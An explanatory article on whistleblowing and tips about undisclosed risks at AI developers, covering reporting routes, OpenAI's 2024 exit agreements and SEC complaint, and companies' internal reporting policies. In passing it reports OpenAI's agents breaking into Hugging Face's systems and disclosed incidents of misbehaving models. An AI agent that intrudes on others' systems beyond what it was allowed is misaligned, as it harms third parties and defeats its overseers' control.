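# Whistleblowing and tips about undisclosed risks at AI developers

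## How an authority learns of a risk that a developer has not disclosed

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger, by a person who knows of it through work, to someone able to act on it. At an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, the whistleblower may be an engineer who has seen a model fail a safety test, a contractor whose job is to break the model's safeguards, or someone who has since left. The recipient may be a manager, a regulator or, in the United States, a state attorney general, who enforces the state's laws. Most of the debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models using the most computation. California's law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations of training computation.

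Whistleblowing at AI developers drew wide attention in 2024, when news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise a company. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Some governments now ask for information about undisclosed risks. New York's attorney general asked AI workers in September 2026 to send her tips through a secure portal, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). A tip is information that an insider or outsider gives an authority without having a duty to do so. In November she set up a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's note *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement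 Unit* (2026).

### Why the developer knows first

In most industries the manufacturer knows more about its product than the state does. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), states that businesses in the manufacturing and distribution chain are the primary source of evidence on product safety, and gives this as a reason to protect insiders. An inspector can at least buy an ordinary product in a shop, but a developer can use an AI model without ever releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to run first inside the companies that build them, and think some may never be released. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment, whether or not the model is also released publicly.

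After a public release, users complain, researchers probe the model, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, which produces evidence whether or not the developer wants it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal deployment gets none of this scrutiny, and the internal version is often riskier. Companies commonly keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with any request, and may let them read proprietary code or launch training runs. The paper contrasts internal deployment with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

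A regulator normally establishes that an activity falls under its rules before it compels the company to disclose information. With an internal model, this process is circular. The regulator needs to know how much computation went into training, what the model can do and who uses it to establish jurisdiction, but it cannot demand those facts until it has jurisdiction.

### The routes to an authority

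AI law relies mainly on self-reporting, in which a developer reports to an authority, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out the deadlines. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, sets limits ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. These deadlines apply only once an incident has occurred. California and New York also require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, but Kwon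 and Casper note that the authority receives only the summary and cannot independently check it against the underlying data.

How often a company voluntarily reports risks depends on its own practices. OpenAI admitted in September 2026 that its disclosures of misbehaving models had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and announced a framework for publishing them more regularly.

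Authorities inspect AI developers mostly by requesting documents, so they need to know what to ask for. One bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and the model. Kwon and Casper observe that a company could ignore its duty to provide these for years if it used the system only internally, and nobody would detect the breach unless a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the model.

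An authority may also learn of an undisclosed risk through outside evaluators, independent organisations that a developer allows to test its models or inspect its records, though they see only what the developer has agreed to show them. The EU code expects signatories to engage outside evaluators for new frontier models and recommends giving them at least twenty business days of access before release. Kodama and Chen explain that the code exempts a developer from this if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

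Injured third parties and the press need no such permission, but their information usually comes late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in on 4 August. Their letter, sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), drew on press reports and Hugging Face's own technical report. Neither source would have existed if the agents had harmed nobody outside OpenAI.

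An authority can also learn of an undisclosed risk from insiders, whose tips have been valuable in other fields. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, attributes nearly $53 billion, or around 70% of the civil fraud money that the US government recovered between 1987 and 2023, to whistleblowers' tips. The comparison with AI is loose, because that money was recovered after a fraud, while a warning about a model is most useful before anything has happened. Kwon and Casper add that the route works only if an insider recognises the problem, understands that a regulator would care, and accepts the risk to their career.

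### Reports, complaints, leaks and resignations

Four different acts tend to go under the name of whistleblowing, and the law treats them differently.

A whistleblower report goes from a person with inside access to someone who can act on it. In 2024, for example, lawyers for OpenAI employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, arguing that the company's exit contracts broke the commission's rules.

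Outsiders' complaints rely on public information. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards required by its own safety framework, the published document describing how a developer tests for and manages severe risks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the extra safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own over long periods, which it said this model could not do. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the safety report OpenAI released alongside the model, but outsiders have no such report for an unreleased model.

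A leak goes to a journalist. On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, described disputes inside OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to release and even train their next systems. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) remarked that the account contained no comparable measurements, which made it hard for outsiders to judge how serious the worries were.

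Someone who resigns publicly to warn of a risk puts their name to the warning and gives up a job. Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a little-known engineer, announced his departure from Anthropic on social media and later told New York's City Council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. His resignation got him a hearing, but a warning about the course of a whole industry gives an investigator little to check.

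A whistleblower's legal position depends largely on who receives the report. The EU whistleblowing directive defines internal reporting as communication within an organisation and external reporting as communication to the competent authorities. Internal channels include hotlines, designated officers and the board. Public disclosure, to the press or the general public, is a third category. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it. Retaliation is any harm inflicted because of the report, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or a lawsuit. A few laws also offer an award, which is money that an authority pays a whistleblower, usually as a share of the penalty it collects.

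US law protects confidential reports to government more than disclosures to the press. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, explains that since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who gives the same secret to a reporter has no such immunity. One argument for this difference is that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. Another is that a published account of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it.

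### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it but must not reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. A confidential reporter has to trust the authority's discretion, but the authority can then assess her position, call her back and use her as a guide to the company's records. The authority can't do this with an anonymous reporter, so if she writes that "the tests were skipped" without saying which tests, it may be unable to pursue the matter.

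A two-way anonymous inbox removes part of that disadvantage. The reporter sends her account through a secure website and keeps a login that isn't linked to her name. An official reads the report and leaves questions in the inbox, such as which model and which weeks it concerns and where the log is stored, and she logs back in to answer. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* works this way. Outsiders cannot always remain anonymous, since the Commission requires a name and contact details from companies that complain about a model they have built into their own products.

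An anonymous reporting channel cannot hide a reporter whose identity the employer can infer from the facts. Suppose twelve people know something, one of them reports it anonymously, and the authority then questions the company. With no other clue, the employer can put the chance that any one of them sent the report at 1 in 12, about 8%. Now suppose one of the twelve had raised the matter with her manager a month earlier, and the employer thinks she is ten times as likely as any of the others to have reported it. With a weight of 10 for her and 1 for each of the eleven others, the chance that she sent the report is 10/21, or 48%. If the report quotes a file that only she and five of the others had opened, the remaining six people are ruled out and the chance rises to 10/15, or 67%. If 600 people had known the fact, the earlier complaint alone would have put the chance at 10/609, less than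 2%.

An employer that is 67% sure who made a report can act without proving anything, and even if its estimates are sound, it will pick the wrong person about one time in three. The details that make a report credible to an official also reduce the number of people who could have made it. Keeping the person's name confidential does not prevent this, because the company can infer who it was from the authority's questions. An authority can make this harder by asking for more than it needs, such as a year of test records on every model instead of the three months it cares about. But employers are getting better at narrowing the list of suspects. Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in the matter, warns that AI makes it easier to search every email, keystroke and website visit.

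### Danger that breaks no law

Ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegality. California's general statute matters most because so many frontier developers have their headquarters there, and it protects employees who report a violation of a law or regulation. The signatories of the 2024 letter, quoted by LawAI, objected that "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". LawAI's guide gives the example of a company that releases a model even though internal tests show that, after a little coaxing, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a bioweapon. Unless the release violates a law or regulation, the general statute does not protect a tester who tells the government.

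Other laws use a wider test. Illinois protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and US federal employees have had a similar standard for decades. Most private-sector staff rely on a patchwork of laws. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) imagines an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body in advance, and concludes that it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. A federal bill that would settle the point was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

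European law is slightly more favourable to the reporter. Better Regulation's *Article 5 Definitions* (2019), which reproduces the directive's wording, shows that "breaches" include both unlawful acts and acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. A lawful act counts only if it defeats the purpose of an existing rule.

People still disagree about what whistleblower protection should cover. A draft of California's expert report on frontier AI seemed to limit it to reports of conduct that violates company policy. LawAI (2025) called this limit highly unusual and advised against it. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), suggests that policymakers consider covering a broader range of activities, with good-faith reporting in cybersecurity as a possible model. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a brief by the Whistleblowing International Network, a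 federation of whistleblower groups, lists three separate grounds for a report to government: significant risk to public welfare, illegality, and violation of a company's public commitments.

The gap also affects what the recipient can do. New York's attorney general asked for reports of unsafe as well as illegal conduct, but Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists only powers to enforce laws on data security, hacking and, from 2027, frontier AI. An official who receives a tip about a danger that violates none of these laws may believe it and still have no case to bring.

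### A test case

The following invented case can be used to compare legal regimes. An engineer learns that her employer, a large frontier developer, has run a new model internally for three months without doing the evaluations it promised in its published safety framework. Eleven of her colleagues also know. Nobody has told an authority, and no harm has occurred.

A 2024 letter to Californian policymakers is a partial precedent. In it, according to Portfolio, two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, claimed that the company had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its internal safety procedures. Their case differs from the engineer's because they had already resigned, whereas she still has her job and no customer has used her model.

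Few of the other routes would reveal what she knows. Without an incident, no reporting deadline applies. The quarterly summary covers the assessments that the developer has made, and it did not make the relevant ones. A watchdog has no public document to compare with the framework.

She may find it hard to say whether she has found a broken public commitment, a violation of the law, or a dangerous model. The broken commitment is the easiest to show, although the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that the company will contest what its framework meant. Whether the breach is illegal depends on the jurisdiction. California makes a large developer's framework binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but elsewhere it may be only a promise. Danger is the hardest to show, because nobody ran the evaluations that would have shown whether the model is dangerous.

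In the first variant, she is a contractor. Developers often use contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and to run safety evaluations, so she may know as much as any employee. But California's whistleblower protections cover only employees, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, though a court might count a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract as an employee. The company could also let her contract lapse instead of dismissing her.

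In the second variant, she works for an outside evaluator and notices the gap when she asks for earlier test results and there are none. LawAI finds that California's frontier AI law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or taking part in a government investigation. The developer can't fire her, but it can end her organisation's access to its models, which would harm her colleagues as well.

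## OpenAI's exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC in 2024

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, and until May 2024 it told people who resigned that they had to sign a release to keep the equity they had earned. The equity took the form of units in a pair of holding companies named Aestas. Under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Employees at most technology companies own their vested shares outright, but anyone who left OpenAI and did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days stood to lose every unit, vested or not.

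A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue over past events, and employers often offer severance pay in exchange. The release that OpenAI sent departing employees also banned them indefinitely from criticising the company. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, acknowledged in a message to staff that the threat to departing employees' equity had been in the paperwork since 2019. Vox, the news site that broke the story, obtained his message and hundreds of pages of documents.

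### How the terms kept people quiet

In one version of the release, OpenAI (2024) let departing employees keep their vested units if they signed, but offered no severance pay or anything else in return. Refusing therefore meant losing money they already regarded as their own.

The departing employee who signed the release promised not to tell anyone outside the company anything disparaging that was likely to harm the reputation of OpenAI or its officers, directors or investors. Unlike defamation law, which punishes only false statements, the release had no exception for true ones, so it could cover an accurate account of a skipped safety test.

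Even after she signed, OpenAI could take back her units and recover damages and legal fees if it proved a breach. She could not quickly sell the units to escape this risk, because OpenAI is private and its equity does not trade on an exchange. Its staff wait for a tender offer, when the company lets them sell to investors, and the Aestas agreement barred any transfer without the company's consent.

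She also promised to keep the terms of the release secret. She could show them to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, partner, parents and children, and was liable if any of them talked. Because of this secrecy, outsiders who noticed that former safety staff rarely criticised OpenAI could not tell whether they were content or bound by contract. Someone deciding whether to sign also could not ask earlier leavers what had happened when they resisted.

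A separate confidentiality clause barred her from disclosing "proprietary information" without written consent from the chief operating officer. The definition included policies, operational procedures and staffing, which would cover most of what a safety researcher knows. She also had to return all company documents, so she would have to rely on memory if she later went to an official.

Under the release, she could still file charges with, or give information to, any state or federal agency. But she gave up any money she might recover as a result, and she had to notify the human resources department promptly if a court or agency ordered her to provide information. This duty did not apply to reports she volunteered, but it meant the company would learn promptly if an investigator used legal powers to question her.

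### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. He refused to sign the exit agreement, though his units were worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. Because he had not signed, he was free to say that he had refused, which alerted outsiders that the agreement existed.

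In its first report, published on 17 May, Vox wrote that the agreement barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision.

On 22 May Vox published documents that made the second claim harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the holding company's papers, which contained the 60-day clause. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that she must sign a release to keep her units. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, but OpenAI did not answer directly when Vox asked how the clauses got there without Altman's knowledge.

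The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. The holding company's agreement gave them 60 days to sign a release, but the release expired after seven. When one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that the seven-day deadline stood. Another, who wanted two more weeks, received an email saying that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. One hired a lawyer instead, and OpenAI sent him new papers in which it dropped the threat to cancel his units but warned that he would be unable to sell them in future tender offers. OpenAI could have blocked those sales and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

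OpenAI then withdrew the terms. It said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual. On 23 May, according to NBC Los Angeles, it wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". This applied whether or not they had signed, so it covered Kokotajlo.

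It is less certain how many people OpenAI freed from the ban on criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it was "a majority" of past employees, and a forum post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, pointed out that few had publicly confirmed their release. OpenAI did not give up its control over sales. A spokesperson said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

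### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there. Seven gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. The other six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

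The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- It would support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
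- It would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

OpenAI had already conceded much of the first demand. The fourth went furthest, because it would permit staff to disclose the company's confidential information. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but argued that until then staff should remain free to go to the public. A company could object that this leaves each employee to judge whether the process is adequate and whether a secret is safe to publish. The signatories answered that the companies had only weak duties to inform governments, so employees were among the few people able to hold them to account.

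The letter described no particular incident, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for offering few details. One possible reason is that OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty of confidentiality, so a former employee could now call the company reckless but not say which test a model had failed. Alternatively, some signatories may have been worried about the direction of the industry and had no specific hidden danger to report.

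### The complaint to the SEC

That same month, whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's contracts. On 1 July they followed it with a seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman, Gary Gensler, and sent a copy to Congress. The Washington Post (2024) obtained the letter from the office of Senator Charles Grassley and reported it on 13 July. The whistleblowers remained anonymous, and their lawyer wrote on behalf of "one or more" of them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024).

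The whistleblowers' main allegations were that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements made staff waive their right to whistleblower awards, required them to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities, and included non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They asked the commission to make OpenAI produce every contract with a non-disclosure clause, tell all past and current employees that they could report to the SEC confidentially, and pay a fine for each improper agreement.

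The legal basis for the complaint was SEC Rule 21F-17, which Whistleblower Network News lists among the provisions that the whistleblowers' law firm thought OpenAI might have broken. The SEC adopted the rule in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that an agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to get approval before discussing the investigations with outsiders, even though it knew of no one the requirement had stopped from reporting.

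The SEC's rule covers private companies such as OpenAI because it applies to any "person". Private companies also issue securities when they sell stakes to investors or grant them to staff. They are exempt from many of the duties to publish accounts, but not from the laws against securities fraud. The Aestas agreement has a notice on its cover about federal limits on selling the interests. The SEC had already enforced the rule against a private company in 2023, when it fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing employees report to the agency but made them give up any whistleblower award.

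The version of the release described above only partly supports the complaint. Like Monolith's contracts, it lets employees file reports but has them waive money, although the waiver is ambiguous. One passage refers to recovery "from OpenAI", but the SEC pays awards itself. Another refers to claims that an agency pursues on the employee's behalf, but the SEC does not sue on behalf of a tipster. A lawyer could argue that neither passage covers an award, but a departing employee with a week to sign might well assume that both do.

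The release gives weaker support to the allegation about consent, because it expressly permits giving information to any agency. But that permission covers only the release itself, which left in force a separate confidentiality agreement that staff had signed on joining. A cautious departing employee could conclude that she still needed consent under that agreement. The whistleblowers may also have relied on stricter wording elsewhere, since OpenAI used more than one version of its exit papers and the complaint also concerned employment contracts.

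OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed the non-disparagement terms. Her statement about the removal did not address past contracts. Former employees who still believed they had waived an award or needed permission would have the same reason to stay silent until someone told them otherwise.

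Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking him to provide, by 15 August, the revised agreements, the number of employees who had requested permission to speak to federal authorities, and the number and outcome of any SEC investigations since 2023. The reporting from that summer mentions no fine, order or settlement. This does not show that the SEC rejected the complaint, because the commission normally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case.

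Even a successful complaint would have protected only some warnings. Suppose the engineer in the test case resigns, and her employer offers her a release like OpenAI's. Rule 21F-17 protects her contact with the SEC if the skipped evaluations point to a possible securities violation, for example because the company had assured investors that it followed its safety framework. Without such a link, the rule does not cover her safety concern. The rule protects any individual, so the same would be true if she were a contractor or an outside evaluator. In none of these roles would it protect her if she spoke to a journalist.

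### Why an unused threat worked

OpenAI said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Vox did not report a case in which it had. Most departing employees signed anyway. For someone with $2 million in units who sees only a 10% chance that the company will cancel them, refusing to sign has an expected cost of $200,000, while signing costs no money. Refusing leaves her free to criticise the company, but that freedom is worth little to her financially, even if the public would benefit greatly from what she might say. Counting the people whom companies have punished would therefore miss most of the effect of such a contract.

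Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told The Washington Post that employers had learned that leaks can cost far more than litigation. By that reasoning, a company such as OpenAI may keep a clause that it expects a court to reject, because most people will obey it without challenging it.

The episode is much weaker evidence that the contracts concealed a particular danger. The documents prove that OpenAI pressured people to stay silent, but not what those people would have said. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his family's wealth, which does not show that others could afford to do the same. A system that depends on people taking such a risk will receive very few reports.

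OpenAI gave up the terms in May, before the whistleblowers complained to the SEC in June. Kwon said his team had noticed the problem about a month before the press did, so the company might have changed the contracts eventually. But its staff were still insisting on the seven-day deadline that spring, and it wrote to former employees only after the story caused an uproar inside the company. Publicity worked quickly against a famous developer that needed to keep the trust of its staff. But publicity did not give former employees an order they could enforce if OpenAI changed its mind, or a right to take part in the next tender offer. The pending federal bill would go further by making waivers of whistleblower rights unenforceable.

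## The reporting channels inside AI companies

In October 2024, five months after it dropped its exit terms, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI is a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. Internal policies matter because most people take a concern to their employer first. AIWI's campaign page *AI Companies* cites the SEC's 2021 report to Congress, in which three-quarters of whistleblower award recipients had first tried to get the problem fixed inside their organisation.

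### A report at OpenAI, step by step

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy is dated 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It is 13 pages long, up from three in the 2024 version, and covers employees, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The policy divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people in the workplace. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

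Under OpenAI's policy, an employee can report misconduct to her manager, to the human resources, legal or security teams, or to Compliance, the team that coordinates how reports are handled. She can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a two-way inbox that Compliance manages. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, who gathers documents, interviews the people involved and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator shares the findings with "the appropriate manager", and together they decide the outcome and any discipline. Barring extenuating circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days, and she hears again when the company has resolved the matter. OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee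 if the allegations are serious enough, but the policy does not require it to.

OpenAI handles AI safety concerns differently. It prefers that staff raise them in ordinary discussions at work, because judging them takes a lot of context. Staff who feel uncomfortable doing so, or who think an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the right people have already made the decision, or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the procedure for misconduct, a limit AIWI doesn't mention when it praises the new deadlines. Someone who raises a safety concern anonymously will hear when the review is over,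 but the policy sets no date for that.

In the test case, the engineer's employer skipped evaluations it had promised. Compliance could treat her report as either an AI safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI's list of AI safety concerns includes noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Its list of misconduct includes violations of AI safety law and intentional violations of its own safety policies. If Compliance treats her report as a safety concern, it will ask whether the right decision makers had enough information. If senior executives knew about the missing evaluations and chose to postpone them, Compliance could answer yes and close the review without finding out whether the model is dangerous or the company broke its promise.

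A reporter who disagrees with the outcome would have little recourse. AIWI found no appeal in OpenAI's policy, no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee in such a case, and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI said that staff could report to a board member or board committee, but the 2026 policy includes neither in its examples of recipients.

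OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, along with taking documents outside the company's computer systems "unless protected by law". An engineer who copies test logs to support her report could therefore be investigated herself. The policy allows her to go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company, and it lists the California attorney general's hotline as one option.

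OpenAI gives people who report concerns stronger confidentiality protections in the European Union than elsewhere, including the United States. An appendix for the EU bars the company from disclosing the person's identity, or information that could reveal it, to anyone except authorised staff unless the person explicitly consents or the law requires it. Elsewhere, OpenAI promises only that it will limit the sharing of names to a limited number of people who need to know.

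### Anthropic's policy on its safety framework

In December 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy that covers suspected noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other policies, which Anthropic had not made public, cover violations of the law and other misconduct.

Anthropic takes anonymous reports through a tool called NAVEX. They go to its Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, unless they concern the officer's own behaviour, in which case they go to the company's president. The officer knows the framework well, but he is also in charge of it, so almost any report that Anthropic has not followed it reflects on him. The engineer would have to decide whether her report was about him, and either way it would reach an executive of the company whose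 conduct she was questioning.

A policy of this kind covers only what the framework still requires, so if a company drops a commitment, an employee can no longer report a breach of it as noncompliance. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds.

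In other respects Anthropic went further than OpenAI. It committed to monitoring compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, and AIWI knew of no other frontier developer that had done so publicly. The policy also seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, though AIWI wanted to clarify the exact scope. If that reading is right, the outside evaluator in the second variant of the test case could report the missing test results to Anthropic without relying on her contact at the company. For members of the public, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for reporting security flaws, payments for people who find weaknesses, and an address where users can report safety problems. Those routes suit flaws in products that outsiders can use, so they would be unlikely to reveal a problem with an unreleased model.

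### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

Google's public code of conduct names channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce, but the Future of Life Institute found no other public whistleblowing policy. Google described more detailed internal rules in its answers to the institute's survey. It said it acknowledges a report within seven days, gives an update within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that a reporter may go to regulators if it misses those deadlines. That is more than OpenAI or Anthropic has promised publicly, but outsiders cannot check Google's description against the text of the internal rules.

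Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the institute could not find, though Meta does publish a link to its reporting line. xAI kept its policy private but answered the survey. Its compliance or legal department oversees reports, and the policy explicitly covers violations of law but not violations of the company's safety framework. Staff may report anonymously, but xAI specified no technical measures to protect their identity. xAI chose "none of the above" when asked which forms of retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or legal action, the policy explicitly prohibits. If the engineer in the test case worked at xAI, she would have to argue that skipping the evaluations was illegal for the policy to clearly cover her.

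### The Future of Life Institute's scores

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute scored the whistleblowing policies of eight companies on a scale from 0 to 10. It used 29 criteria in five groups and drew on public documents and the companies' survey answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the five group averages.

| Company | Channels and coverage | Protection from retaliation | Investigation | Governance of the system | AI safety provisions | Overall |
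|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |

The order of the top three companies means little. Averaging the 29 criteria without grouping them gives OpenAI 5.2, Google 5.1 and Anthropic 5.0. The differences between groups of criteria are more informative: the leading companies made it fairly easy to submit a report but committed to very little afterwards. No company scored any points for acknowledging reports within seven days, letting the reporter appeal, watching for retaliation for a year after an investigation, or having an outsider certify the system.

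The institute did not always accept companies' survey answers. It gave Google zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, which Google had claimed to do. But some scores look generous. OpenAI received 10 out of 10 for protecting responsible disclosure to the media when other channels fail, although its note on that survey answer mentioned only disclosures to government agencies. Even the best scores are high only by the standards of this industry. AIWI cites a comparison of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three.

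The scores also predate Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's revision. The institute published a newer edition of its index in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June, and its website still listed that edition as current in early December. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas. Three of the four indicators in one area, governance and accountability, concern whistleblowing: how open the policy is, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who reported. Anthropic got a B in this area, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French company Mistral failed. These grades aren't comparable with the 2025 scores because they also cover company structure and past conduct.

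The institute called Meta's policy scores reasonable but counted its past conduct heavily against it, saying that Meta had undermined the scores by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The best-known dispute of this kind involves Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical book about the company. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta enforced an arbitration clause in her contract that barred her from promoting the book.

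### The Publish Your Policies campaign

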